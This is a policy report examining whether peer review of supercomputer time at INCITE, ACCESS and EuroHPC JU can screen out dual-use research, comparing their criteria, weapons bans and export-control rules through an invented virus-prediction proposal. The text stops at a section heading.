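# Scientific merit review of supercomputer allocations as a screen for dual-use research

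## How public supercomputer time is awarded and what a dual-use screen is

Public supercomputers are very large computers that governments fund and open to outside researchers. Scientists apply for time on them much as they apply for grants. Other experts judge the scientific quality of each proposed project, computing staff check that the software will run, and the best projects receive time. Some research on these machines is dual-use, meaning that it serves a good purpose but someone could use its results to cause harm. Experts already read the larger proposals before the computing starts, so this review might also catch dangerous projects, though a review that selects good science may not be able to do this.

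### Why the time is scarce

A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, wired together so that they can work on one problem. Time is usually measured in node-hours, and one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. An allocation is a grant of time on a shared machine, usually free and for a fixed period. INCITE (2026), a US Department of Energy programme, lists a typical large allocation to Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who studies the structure and reactions of atomic nuclei. It consists of 1,000,000 node-hours on a machine called Frontier, 1,200,000 on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris. A million node-hours would run a thousand nodes continuously for about six weeks.

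Totals from different programmes are at best roughly comparable, because a node-hour provides different amounts of computing on different machines. Some programmes count in core-hours instead, a core being one of the processing units inside a node. In a 2023 table of offers, EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, equated 5,000 node-hours on the processor part of the Slovenian machine Vega with 640,000 core-hours, or 128 cores to a node. A node on the main part of Italy's Leonardo counted as only 32 cores, but those nodes also have graphics chips that do most of the computing.

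A supercomputer has a fixed number of node-hours in a year, and unused hours are lost. Price does little to limit demand, because access to the European machines is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and INCITE recovers its full costs only from users who want to keep their results proprietary. These programmes also control only part of each machine's time. INCITE awards up to 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and EuroHPC JU manages between 35 and 50 percent of the capacity of its systems, depending on their class.

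Demand easily fills the remaining time. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing centre that houses Frontier, announced that INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and awarded time to 75 projects. Neither number separates new proposals from renewals, so 75 out of 143 is not the success rate for new proposals. In Europe, EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023) records that about 875 million core-hours were awarded and that every operational system was fully allocated by the end of 2022.

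### The four programmes

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the main way to get computing time at the Department of Energy's two leadership computing centres, Oak Ridge and Argonne. Researchers from any country may apply. The US National Science Foundation funds ACCESS, which allocates time on a varied set of machines to researchers based in the United States, in any field from physics to the arts.

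PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, was the earlier European scheme. Its managing director, Bogaerts (2025), writes in *PRACE's shift to a user-centric association* that PRACE was founded as a non-profit association in 2010 and has awarded more than 32.5 billion core-hours to 947 projects. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) began in 2018, buys its own supercomputers, and has since taken over PRACE's role. By December 2025 it had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to about 2,334 projects (EuroHPC JU, *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2025).

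PRACE handed over peer review to EuroHPC JU in stages, which is why accounts give different dates. When the first EuroHPC machines came into service, PRACE ran the review for them on EuroHPC JU's behalf. EuroHPC JU took over managing that review at the end of 2022. PRACE's own programme ended on 31 March 2023, when the allocations from its 24th call ran out. PRACE continues as an association of users and computing centres. Bogaerts reports that it signed a contract in February 2024 to operate the online review tool for EuroHPC JU.

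### From proposal to award

INCITE's round for 2027 computing time is typical. The call opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. INCITE encourages applicants to first ask the centres for a smaller block of "director's discretionary" time, so they can adapt their code to the machine and collect the performance figures a proposal needs. The principal investigator (PI), who leads the project and answers for it to the computing centre, then submits the proposal.

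Proposals then go through merit review, in which experts judge the scientific quality, expected impact, methods and team, and technical assessment, in which computing staff check that the code will run and use the machine efficiently. At INCITE, international panels, one for each discipline, carry out the merit review in a process that takes about four months. A committee of INCITE's manager and the management of the two centres makes the final choice, mainly from the panels' rankings. Before the winners can log in, their institutions must sign a user agreement with the centre. Principal investigators submit periodic reports, and multi-year awards are reviewed annually.

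ACCESS requires longer applications and closer review for larger requests. It asks for only an abstract at its lowest tier, Explore, and one page at the next, Discover. It usually decides within two weeks. Accelerate requests need three to five pages, which members of a review committee read. Only Maximize requests, the largest, go before the full panel, which meets twice a year. The panel recommends an amount for each project without considering how much computing time is available. If the recommendations total far more than the available time, staff use a formula to reduce them all, cutting large awards more than small ones.

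EuroHPC JU sorts its applicants in a similar way. According to *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide for Czech users by the National Competence Centre in HPC, a team that wants to test its code can get a few hundred node-hours within two weeks of a monthly cut-off date, after only a technical check. A team that wants up to 3 million node-hours applies for Extreme Scale access and waits six months for peer review. In these larger calls, scientists judge the science and computing-centre staff judge feasibility, according to Guerreiro's *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (2024). An Access Resource Committee of scientists and engineers then ranks the proposals and recommends awards (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The Governing Board approves each selection, as the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows. The most recent approval, for an Extreme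 Scale round, appeared on 17 November 2026.

So at both INCITE and EuroHPC JU, the people who read the science closely advise, and other people decide.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The phrase "dual use" has two common meanings, and a rule written for one may do nothing about the other.

In one sense, a technology is dual-use if it has both civil and military applications. For example, engineers can use software that simulates airflow through a jet engine to design engines for airliners or fighters. Export controls deal with this kind of technology. INCITE tells applicants whose software has an Export Control Classification Number, a label under US export rules, to give the number in the proposal and work out suitable data protection with the centre.

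In the other sense, research is dual-use if it is legitimate and useful but someone could misuse what it produces. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop on biology done by computer, gives the example of a model that predicts what a protein does from a DNA sequence. The model would be valuable to medicine, but someone else could repurpose it to engineer a harmful biological agent. The misuse need not involve an army and could come from a stranger who downloads the model years later.

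The two senses of "dual-use" overlap, but research can fit either one without fitting the other. An engine code can have military customers without giving anyone a new means of mass harm, and a protein model can be dangerous even if no defence ministry has shown interest in it. It is clearer to call the civil-military sense "military use" and to reserve "dual-use research" for beneficial research that is open to misuse.

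US policy defined a narrower class within the second sense, called dual-use research of concern (DURC). The government's May 2024 policy, which the National Academies quote, defined it as life-science research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misapply to do harm with minor or no modification. The harm must be a significant threat with possible consequences for public health and safety, crops, other plants or animals, the environment, materiel (military equipment and supplies), or national security. President Trump rescinded the policy by executive order in May 2025 and ordered a replacement, but its wording still usefully describes what a reviewer would look for.

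The definition covers only life science, so it excludes work on explosives or on attacks against computer networks, however dangerous. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" means that researchers need not foresee every remote possibility. "Only minor" modification limits the definition to results that are nearly ready for misuse, a criterion that is hard to apply to computational work. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether retraining a general protein model to design toxins would be a minor change or a substantial project of its own.

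### What a screen has to do

A dual-use screen must both identify hazardous projects and lead someone to change them, refer them to specialists or refuse them. A review of proposals can work as a screen only if five conditions hold.

1. Someone reviews the project. If a small request gets only a technical check, no scientist has considered what the results could do.
2. The proposal reveals the hazard. Reviewers mostly know what the applicant chose to write. A proposal for the protein model could describe its medical purpose fully and honestly and never mention what else the model might design.
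3. A reviewer recognises the hazard. The telling detail may be there on the page and mean nothing to a specialist in molecular simulation who has never had reason to think about weapons.
4. The reviewer reports it and someone acts. A worried remark among the comments on a proposal has no effect unless it reaches a person who can hold up the award, and who knows that doing so is part of the job.
5. The work run matches the work approved. An allocation often lasts a year or more. If the team changes direction in that time, or adds a calculation that the proposal left out, the reviewers approved a different project from the one on the machine.

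A hazardous project gets through if any one of these fails. Even expert biosecurity reviewers could miss a hazard that the proposal leaves out.

The screen can miss most hazardous projects even if each condition usually holds. If, for illustration, each of the five conditions holds for 80 percent of the hazardous projects that met the earlier ones, the screen stops 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of all hazardous projects. Making one condition hold every time would raise that share only to 41 percent.

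This arithmetic runs the opposite way from a common argument in biosecurity for combining imperfect safeguards. Many participants in the workshop hosted by the National Academies favoured a "Swiss cheese" approach, which places several such safeguards along the course of a research project so that a hazard must get past all of them. Two screens that each stop a third of hazardous projects would together stop five in nine, if their failures were independent. That is a fair reason to want even a poor screen at the supercomputer, provided that it stops some hazardous projects. A hazard can get through a single screen if any one of the five conditions fails, so a review in which one condition never holds adds no protection.

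Merit review exists to divide too little machine time among too many good projects. ACCESS describes its allocation process as having a "curation role when demand for resources exceeds the available supply". Catching hazards would be an added purpose, and success at rationing is no evidence that merit review can do it. A proposal wins or loses against the others in its round, or has its award trimmed because the machine is full. A project's hazards do not depend on its competitors, and the most dangerous project in a round may also be the best science in it. Programmes that relax the rationing also stop comparing proposals. Guerreiro explained that in EuroHPC JU's call for AI projects in late 2024, two experts scored each proposal and any that passed a threshold received time, first come, first served.

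High rejection rates can make a review look stricter about hazardous research than it is. PRACE rejected 31 of the 62 eligible proposals in its 24th call. If hazard had nothing to do with scientific merit, a call like that would reject about half of any hazardous projects by chance, along with half of the harmless ones, and the rejected applicants could improve their proposals and apply elsewhere. If the results most open to misuse also tend to impress reviewers, the call would reject fewer than half of the hazardous projects.

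## What reviewers are asked to judge

Reviewers of large requests judge whether the science is good, whether the team can carry it out and whether the work needs the supercomputer. The criteria that INCITE, ACCESS and EuroHPC JU publish for these reviewers do not mention misuse of the results, though some of the questions are broad enough for a worried reviewer to raise it. The programmes differ in how much scope they give reviewers to do this and in how a critical comment affects an award.

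### INCITE

INCITE (2024) describes its procedure in a policy document from December 2024. The call and reviewer questionnaires for 2027 computing time, published in spring 2026, follow the same procedure. INCITE (2026) told applicants in a webinar that they can no longer request time on Argonne's Polaris machine.

INCITE's manager sets up the review panels each year, and their number and subjects depend on the proposals received. Typical panels include experts in materials science, computational biology, engineering and chemistry. At least half of the members are senior figures, such as department heads, fellows of a scientific society or managers at other research facilities. Between 10 and 15 percent work outside the United States. INCITE looks for people with a working knowledge of the computational problems in their field. It can also seek further expertise by mail or telephone. It could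 consult a biosecurity specialist about a single proposal in this way, though the policy does not mention this use.

Each proposal has one primary and two secondary reviewers. The other panel members can also read it unless they have a conflict of interest, so more than three scientists could notice something worrying. The panel then meets in person, discusses every proposal and settles the ratings and rankings.

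INCITE (2026) publishes the panel's questionnaire, which applicants can use to prepare. Reviewers first assess the importance of the research, stating what problem the project addresses, how likely it is to produce high-impact advances, how original it is and what its broader impact is. They then judge whether the methods are likely to lead to valid conclusions, whether the algorithms are the most appropriate ones and whether the milestones are clear. They comment on the team's qualifications and, where appropriate, on the principal investigator's reputation and recent work. Finally, they consider whether the project needs a machine this large and whether the team has estimated its computing time sensibly.

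Each INCITE reviewer gives a proposal one of four ratings: Excellent, Very Good, Good or Poor. Under INCITE's definitions, an Excellent proposal addresses a "high-impact, key scientific/technical question", has a well-developed method and comes from top experts in the field. A Poor one promises little progress, describes its method incompletely and would be better suited to another computer. No rating lets a reviewer indicate that a project is both brilliant and dangerous.

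The question about broader impact is the best place on the form to raise a hazard. Its wording does not restrict answers to benefits, so a reviewer could reasonably mention harm. But the only guidance is that answers for industry proposals can include economic or strategic business impact, which suggests that INCITE had benefits in mind. Impact also counts in a project's favour. INCITE's 2027 call describes potential impact as "the predominant determinant for awards", and the ratings depend on how large the impact is, whether it is good or bad.

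Computing specialists carry out a separate technical assessment of each proposal, with at least one reviewer from each of the two centres. In its questionnaire, INCITE (2026) directs them to the benchmarking data, which are measurements of the code's performance in trial runs. They judge whether the project needs a leading-class machine, whether it is ready to use one and whether the planned simulations are reasonable. They may question the principal investigator about anything vague or incomplete. A good technical assessment is not enough to win an award. If the assessment is weak, the team may receive a small preparatory allocation so that it can apply again later.

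INCITE's awards committee, made up of the programme's manager and the centres' management, combines the two assessments and determines how much time each of the top-ranked projects needs. Historically, only the top quarter to a third of new proposals have received awards. The committee may also weigh "additional considerations". INCITE's example is promoting supercomputing among underrepresented communities, but the phrase is broad enough to include a hazard if someone brought one to the committee's attention.

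Applicants receive the written reports with the decision, including at least three from the panel and two from the technical reviewers, but INCITE withholds the ratings and rankings. Applicants can therefore read anything a reviewer writes in a report about possible misuse. They can also appeal, and INCITE considers whether there was an error in the process, such as a clerical mistake.

### ACCESS

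The largest ACCESS requests go to a committee of volunteers from universities, laboratories, companies and other research organisations in the United States. Each member has expertise in at least one area of computational science or engineering and serves for about three years, renewable once. Members may hold ACCESS allocations themselves. Reviewers receive requests in their own field, and ACCESS may seek outside comments if no member knows the subject well enough.

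ACCESS gives the committee four criteria:

- **Methodology:** whether the tools, methods and approaches suit the research objectives.
- **Research plan:** whether the computational experiments are "necessary and sufficient" to answer the research questions.
- **Efficient use:** whether the team has chosen suitable machines and will use them well.
- **Supporting grants:** whether the request matches the aims and scale of the grants that pay for the work.

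Under these criteria, reviewers mostly take the project's purpose as given. ACCESS reviewers judge intellectual merit only if the project has no grant that went through its own merit review, so they have less occasion than INCITE's panels to consider what the results might lead to.

The first three criteria come almost word for word from XSEDE, the programme that preceded ACCESS. The manual XSEDE (2018) gave its reviewers describes the work in more detail than the current policies do. The committee had about 40 members, and staff tried to give each no more than ten requests per meeting. Each request had two to four reviewers, with more for the larger ones. A request's reviewers conferred for five to ten minutes the evening before the main meeting and tried to agree on an amount. The next morning the full panel discussed the largest requests, then split into sessions on life sciences, physical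 sciences and materials research.

The only grounds for rejection listed in XSEDE's manual are failing to describe the other computers a team had access to and failing to supply proper data on the performance of its code. Reviewers also had a "Reject" rating at the bottom of a six-step scale, so they could turn down a request for other reasons. But the reviewers' checklist, which XSEDE also posted for applicants, contains nothing about harm. Applicants received the reviewers' comments unedited.

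The ACCESS panel mainly decides how much computing time to recommend. Under the current policies, serious concerns about the research plan "may lead to reduced allocation awards", and the panel can also move a request to a smaller tier. A reduction makes sense if a team has planned twice as many simulations as it needs, but it is a poor remedy for a hazard, because a team with 20 percent less time could still finish the dangerous part of its work.

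To be eligible for ACCESS, researchers must intend to publish their work, and ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential projects. Proposals from companies go through an additional screening to verify that the work will be open. This is a sensible condition for free public computing time, but it fits poorly with one common way of handling dual-use research, which is to let a project go ahead and keep its most dangerous results private.

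The review is fairly quick. In the first round of 2026, applications closed on 31 January, the panel met on 9 March and awards started on 1 April, according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*.

### EuroHPC JU and PRACE

EuroHPC JU (2024) set out its procedure in a call for AI and data-intensive projects. Its peer-review office first checked the paperwork and rejected, for example, proposals on an outdated template. The computing centre that would host the project then decided whether the work was technically feasible, and a project it rejected could not receive an award.

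Two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria. "Excellence" meant the quality and merit of the project. "Innovation and impact" meant how new the work was and what it might contribute. "Quality and efficiency of the implementation" meant whether the work plan was good enough to deliver the results. A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. A proposal below the threshold received nothing, even if computing time was available.

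EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which has cut-off dates throughout 2026, keeps the same three criteria and the first-come, first-served rule. Successful teams get access within a month of the cut-off date, for six months instead of the earlier twelve.

This newer call names only excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation as criteria, although its stated focus is "ethical Artificial Intelligence". *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers* (Maj and Ciżnicki, 2025) also describes alignment with EuroHPC JU's ethical and strategic priorities as part of the evaluation, but the call does not list this as a criterion. An expert with an ethical objection would have to express it as a low mark on one of the three criteria. The 2024 call listed a promise not to use the results for military purposes among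 the obligations of successful applicants, but experts did not score it.

Larger requests get a fuller review on the same three criteria. According to Guerreiro, those taking part include scientists serving as external reviewers, rapporteurs, and chairs of subject panels and committees, as well as technical reviewers and representatives of the computing centres. The Access Resource Committee then ranks the proposals by what EuroHPC JU calls "scientific and technical excellence". In its May 2026 announcement of the *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026), EuroHPC JU again said that applicants need scientific excellence and technical readiness.

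EuroHPC JU has been less selective than INCITE. Guerreiro's figures for each country add up to 289 awards from 427 proposals by November 2024, or about two in three. The true success rate may have been higher if the 427 include proposals still under evaluation.

PRACE's review was the model for this system. EuroHPC JU (2021) said it had designed its access policy in close collaboration with PRACE and that both organisations' calls used the same application portal and review tool. When EuroHPC JU later took over the review, it described PRACE's processes since 2010 as "very similar". The current procedure is therefore a reasonable guide to how PRACE judged large requests, though the exact criteria and scores may have differed.

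### The procedures compared

| Programme | Criteria | Reviewers per proposal | Who decides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Merit and impact, method, team, requested resources; separate technical assessment | Three from the panel, at least two technical | Awards committee of INCITE's manager and the centres' management | About five months from deadline to announcement |
| ACCESS, largest requests | Methodology, research plan, efficient use, fit with supporting grants | Two to four under XSEDE in 2018 | Panel recommends an amount; staff and computing centres make any cuts | About six weeks from deadline to notification |
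| EuroHPC JU, AI for science | Excellence, innovation and impact, implementation; separate technical assessment | Two experts in the 2024 AI call | Pass marks, then order of arrival | Up to one month from cut-off to access |
| EuroHPC JU, Regular and Extreme Scale | The same three criteria; separate technical assessment | External reviewers and a rapporteur, then a panel | Access Resource Committee recommends; Governing Board approves | Up to four months (Regular) or six months (Extreme Scale) from cut-off to access |
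| PRACE, until 2023 | Peer review very similar to EuroHPC JU's | – | – | – |

### A virus model under review

An invented proposal illustrates what these criteria lead reviewers to write. Suppose a university group wants to train a model to predict how mutations change the behaviour of a respiratory virus, including how easily it infects human cells and escapes existing immunity. The group will train the model on published data in the first year. In the second year it will make predictions for many possible variants and publish them with the model, so that vaccine developers can prepare for a dangerous variant before it appears. It requests 800,000 node-hours a year. The principal investigator is well known, and the code has performed well in tests.

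The proposal is honest and its purpose is good. But the applicants do not discuss how a list of variants to guard against could also help someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

An INCITE reviewer in computational biology would find a lot to praise. On the importance of the research, the reviewer might write that better forecasts of viral evolution would be a major advance and that no earlier model has covered so many variants. On broader impact, the reviewer would say that health authorities could update vaccines sooner. The comments on method would probably address whether the group tests its model on variants left out of the training data. The team is strong and the milestones are clear, so the reviewer would rate the proposal Excellent. The technical reviewers would add that the code runs efficiently on a large part of the machine, and might ask how the group plans to store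 its output.

The group would describe its plan to publish the predictions as a matter of data management, because the form's question about releasing data appears among those about storage. INCITE (2024), in its proposal template for 2025 awards, asked applicants who intended to release data to specify how much, for what scientific purpose, with what tool and from where. The group would answer that it will share 20 terabytes through a public repository for use in vaccine research. A biosecurity expert would want to know about this release before almost anything else.

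Good scientific advice could make the project more hazardous. INCITE's reviewers consider whether the analyses are "adequately developed", and a careful reviewer might object that the group covers too few variants or should do more to confirm its predictions. If the group followed that advice, its results would be more useful to vaccine developers and to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

An ACCESS reviewer would write mostly about the computing and nothing about what the finished model could do. The reviewer would ask whether the group needs to train the model ten times with different settings or only six, whether graphics processors are the right choice, and whether the group has shown that its code uses them well. If a health agency's grant pays for the research, the reviewer checks that the request fits the grant and does not assess the science again. The review would probably be favourable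 and recommend 600,000 node-hours instead of 800,000.

EuroHPC JU's reviewers would express the same opinions as three marks. An expert might give 4.5 for excellence, 4.5 for innovation and impact, and 3.5 for implementation because the work plan is a little vague about testing. The total would be 12.5, above the 10 that a proposal needed in 2024. PRACE's reviewers would probably have made similar comments, because EuroHPC JU followed PRACE's procedure closely.

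At INCITE, a reviewer who does see the danger can describe it under broader impact and raise it at the panel meeting, where other experts can respond. The panel must then decide, without guidance from INCITE's definitions, whether the danger should affect the rating. If it still rates the proposal Excellent, the awards committee receives the warning as a remark in the report on a highly ranked project.

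The ACCESS reviewer's closest option is to express concern about the research plan. The panel could recommend less time or reject the request, but the criterion is whether the experiments answer the research questions, and these experiments do.

EuroHPC JU's pass marks give a reviewer more power in one respect, because a proposal fails if any mark is below 3. A proposal with marks of 5, 5 and 2.9 would fail despite totalling 12.9. A worried expert could therefore try to stop the virus model by marking it down on innovation and impact. That mark would indicate that the project was unlikely to contribute much, when the expert believes the opposite. Unless the written comments gave the real reason, the applicants would conclude that they had undersold their work, and they could apply again with a stronger case for its impact. In the 2024 AI call the two experts also had no consensus meeting,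 so neither would have had to explain such a mark to the other.

If the project wins a multi-year award at INCITE, reviewers look at it again during the first year. INCITE (2026) tells them that it typically grants a second year unless the project has changed significantly in scope or is unlikely to use the machine successfully. They also check whether the group has met its milestones. A model that already predicts the behaviour of new variants accurately would count as a success and a reason to continue. If the group wanted to add a second, more dangerous virus, the reviewers would have a reason to examine the change in scope, but they would still be judging whether the new plan was good enough science for INCITE.

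## What the programmes say about weapons, military use and dual-use research

The virus group would also have to accept the computing centre's conditions of use, which reviewers do not apply. Centres set these conditions for all users, and some cover weapons, military use or the export of sensitive technology. They come closer to addressing misuse than anything on the review forms. But they mostly concern what the researchers themselves do, while the danger in a project like the virus model is what other people could do with its results.

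### Weapons bans at two American laboratories

OLCF forbids its users to work on "the design or development of nuclear, biological, or chemical weapons" or any other weapons of mass destruction. Every principal investigator and user must accept this rule to get access, so it covers a small test allocation as well as a million node-hours on Frontier. The rule is Oak Ridge's own, and an INCITE project that also computes at Argonne must follow Argonne's terms there.

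The ban appears under the heading "Prohibited Data", in a list of national security information that users may not store, manipulate or access remotely. The list also includes classified information and information about naval nuclear propulsion. This suggests that OLCF wrote the ban mainly to keep secrets off a shared research machine. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) warns users that foreign nationals may be on the system while their code is running.

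The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), another Department of Energy laboratory, has nearly the same ban but also includes radiological weapons. According to NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, its research systems have only the low level of protection under federal security standards. That is a good reason to keep weapons data off them, however much the laboratory trusts its users.

The wording also covers work that uses no classified information. For example, a team that designed a chemical weapon entirely from published papers would break the rule.

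The principal investigator has to decide whether the ban applies. OLCF makes investigators and users "strictly responsible for knowing" whether their project generates prohibited data, and gives a help-desk address for questions. It does not require them to explain their answer, and its policies do not assign anyone to check it. This makes it hard for investigators to claim afterwards that they did not know the rule applied. But it is a weak screen, because investigators can deliberately stay silent about a danger or may never have thought about it.

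OLCF would have ample power to act if it discovered a weapons project. It may monitor all activity on its systems and open any file without notice, and both staff and users must report misuse. It can disable accounts, and offenders may lose their Department of Energy allocations or face legal action. A reviewer who recognised a weapons project could therefore cite a clear rule without having to mark down its science. Recognising one could be hard, however, because an administrator who opened the virus group's files would find training data and model parameters, much as in any other machine-learning project.

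### The export-control check

OLCF also checks projects for export control, the laws that limit which technology may go to which foreign countries and people. Under OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), the project description in every application for time undergoes an export-control review. If the project is controlled, the investigator must work with the export-control group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which decides case by case what the team must do. OLCF will not process any accounts for a project until it has the investigator's signed agreement.

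This check covers more projects than merit review because it includes requests too small for a scientific panel. After the award, the investigator must keep all work within the approved scope and report any change so that the laboratory can reassess export-control concerns. INCITE projects must report every quarter. If a report is a month late, OLCF blocks the project from submitting new jobs, and if it is three months late, OLCF suspends all project members' logins.

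The export-control check therefore largely meets two of the five conditions for a working screen, because the laboratory reviews every project and does so again if the plan changes. But export-control staff are checking whether the law restricts a piece of software or data, and who may have access to it. For the most sensitive projects, OLCF checks the nationality of each new user and confines the data to a restricted directory. These measures keep controlled technology from the wrong users, but they do not deal with a dangerous result that the team is free to publish.

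OLCF exempts "fundamental research and/or publicly available information" from its security rules for sensitive data. In US export law, fundamental research broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The virus group plans to publish its model and all its predictions, so its work would probably qualify.

Most export controls no longer apply if a team intends to publish, but publication would give a stranger the list of dangerous variants. The programmes also encourage publication. OLCF asks users of its non-proprietary facilities to make their best efforts to publish, and ACCESS awards time only for open research and for education and training.

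Restrictions on who can get access have the same limitation. OLCF's 2024 agreement denies access to applicants who fall under US restrictions on Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Someone in one of those countries could still download the group's predictions from a public repository.

ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) leaves more to users, who must work out with their institution and the computing centre which regulations apply to them. It bans any unlawful use of the machines and requires users to comply with export-control law. The policy does not mention weapons, but its ban on unlawful use would cover work on a biological weapon, which is a crime in the United States. Users must also follow the rules of each centre whose machine they use, so a centre could add its own weapons ban.

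Principal investigators at ACCESS must vet the people they add to a project and make sure none is subject to a federal research-security prohibition. Users accept ACCESS's policy when they create an account and again every 12 months. Users must also keep to the goals in their approved request, so a group studying viruses would comply if it did exactly what it had proposed.

### The European promise about military use

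EuroHPC JU has addressed military use rather than weapons. Its 2024 AI call, *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode*, committed applicants not to use their results for military purposes. The commitment is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on dissemination. The same paragraph allows EuroHPC JU to publish each project's final report from one year after the allocation ends.

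The call does not define "military purposes" or name anyone to check that applicants keep their promise about military use. It sets no penalty for breaking that promise, although EuroHPC JU may bar a research group from future calls if it fails to submit a final report. The promise also binds only the applicant, so a defence ministry, or anyone else, could read the published report and use its findings.

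The promise was consistent with European law when EuroHPC JU issued that call. Under the 2021 regulation that set up the organisation in its present form, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, use of the supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications". But another article required the executive director to grant direct access, at the EU's request, in cases the EU considered essential for its security and defence. Peer review was supposed to cover ordinary free access, so a defence project with direct access could use the machine without any merit reviewer reading about it.

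The EU has since dropped the civilian focus. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) would have allowed "civilian and security applications". The law that followed, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), removed the reference to civilian applications without replacing it. The machines are now open to public and private users, mainly for publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller companies. The Council also told EuroHPC JU's Governing Board to write specific access rules for security projects on AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for developing and running AI models.

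EU funding rules have moved in the same direction. Under the European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025), the Digital Europe Programme gains the aim of supporting and accelerating "dual-use projects". That programme pays for buying and running EuroHPC machines and supplies up to €2.14 billion of the EU's maximum €4.12 billion contribution to EuroHPC JU. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, still focuses exclusively on civil applications, except in a scheme for start-ups and other small companies. In the final regulation on EUR-Lex, lawmakers describe support for dual-use and defence technologies as a step towards European defence readiness. They use "dual-use" to mean having both civil and military uses, and they treat it as something to encourage.

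The regulation no longer sets a general civilian focus to back up the promise, but this does not automatically cancel it. The Governing Board still sets the conditions of access and could go on asking applicants to renounce military use. EuroHPC JU's page for its current AI for Science call does not mention military use, but it leaves applicants' obligations to separate documents, which may still include the promise.

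### How a dangerous project can satisfy every rule

The table compares the rules. None of them is among the criteria on which merit reviewers judge a proposal.

| Rule | What it covers | Who checks | When | Do merit reviewers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban (OLCF, NLR) | Design or development of weapons of mass destruction | The principal investigator and users | Throughout the project; users renew their access every year | Not part of INCITE's review |
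| Export-control check (OLCF) | Technology, software and data under export restrictions | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | On the project description, and again if the scope changes | They may see a software classification number in an INCITE proposal |
| Lawful-use rule (ACCESS) | Illegal activity, including breaches of export law | Users and the principal investigator | On opening an account and every 12 months | Not part of ACCESS's review |
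| Promise about military use (EuroHPC JU, 2024 AI call) | The applicant's own use of the results | Nobody named in the call | An obligation of successful applicants | It is in the call, but they do not score it |

The virus group could truthfully satisfy all of them. At Oak Ridge, the principal investigator would consider whether the project designs or develops a biological weapon. The project is meant to help vaccine developers, and most colleagues would agree that this is not weapons work. The ban depends only on what the team is trying to make, even if an attacker could use its list of variants.

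OLCF could try to read its ban more broadly and treat such a list as a step in developing a weapon. That reading would cover the virus model, but also much ordinary research on vaccines and antiviral drugs, which depends on knowing how viruses escape immunity. A project either falls under the ban or does not, so OLCF could not use the rule to let the group continue on condition that it kept its most dangerous predictions private.

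The export-control review would probably end quickly because the group plans to publish. Even if its virus is on an export-control list, those controls generally do not cover published information about it.

In Europe, the group could promise not to use its results for military purposes and keep that promise, because it works with health authorities and has no interest in military work. The promise could even stop the wrong project, such as an engineering team's harmless airflow simulations to improve a military transport plane.

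The same gap exists in computer security. OLCF prohibits users from intentionally introducing or using malicious software, such as viruses and worms, which protects the centre's own machines. But a team could train a model to find weaknesses in other people's software without bringing a virus onto the system, and then publish a tool very useful to attackers.

### Whether computing calls have dual-use criteria

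Ten documents from the American and European programmes provide a partial test of the claim that most calls for computing time lack criteria for dual-use research of concern (DURC). Five are American: OLCF's policy guides, its agreement for principal investigators, its rules for sensitive data, NLR's appropriate use policy and ACCESS's acceptable use policy. The others are the 2021 EuroHPC regulation, its 2026 amendment, the 2024 AI call, the page for the current AI for Science call and EuroHPC JU's general page on access.

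The American documents contain the two weapons bans, the export-control rules and general conditions on lawful use and security. EuroHPC JU's access page lists three general commitments for users: to acknowledge the computing time in publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a final report. The two calls add the scoring criteria, and the 2024 call also adds the promise about military use. The 2021 regulation's articles on use and access cover who may use the machines, on what terms and for which broad purposes.

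Neither these rules nor the review criteria of INCITE, ACCESS and EuroHPC JU require applicants to state whether their results could be misused, or reviewers to assess this.

The closest thing to an exception is the 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC regulation, in which the Council of the European Union created an advisory group on quantum technologies. The group's remit includes security measures "with specific consideration of dual-use risks", but the group advises on EuroHPC JU's long-term strategy and does not review applications for computing time.

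Two other European texts mention dual use but do not set rules for screening supercomputer allocations. The European Parliament added an award criterion, the project's "trans-European dimension", for Digital Europe calls intended to support dual-use technology. This criterion rewards cooperation across borders and does not assess hazard. In June 2026 the European Commission revised the ethics section of its model grant agreement for Horizon Europe to provide for calls that allow dual use, but that agreement governs research grants, not awards of free computing time.

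The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that INCITE, ACCESS and EuroHPC JU have no published DURC criterion for proposal reviewers. These programmes are among the largest of their kind, but they are not a representative sample of computing calls worldwide. The US NAIRR pilot and the UK's AI Research Resource offer computing for AI research under separate arrangements, and Germany, Japan, Canada and Switzerland have national programmes. Any of these could ask applicants about misuse. It is plausible that most do not, but the rules of three programmes are not enough to establish that.

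## Hazardous research that runs on computers

A programme would have to tell reviewers what dual-use research looks like when it runs on a computer before asking them to look for it. Biologists have come closest to describing this, with a published list of worrying capabilities that an AI model might have. Applying the list at a computing centre would be harder than writing it, because projects that raise these worries range from an overnight run on an office computer to months on thousands of chips.

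### The capabilities of concern

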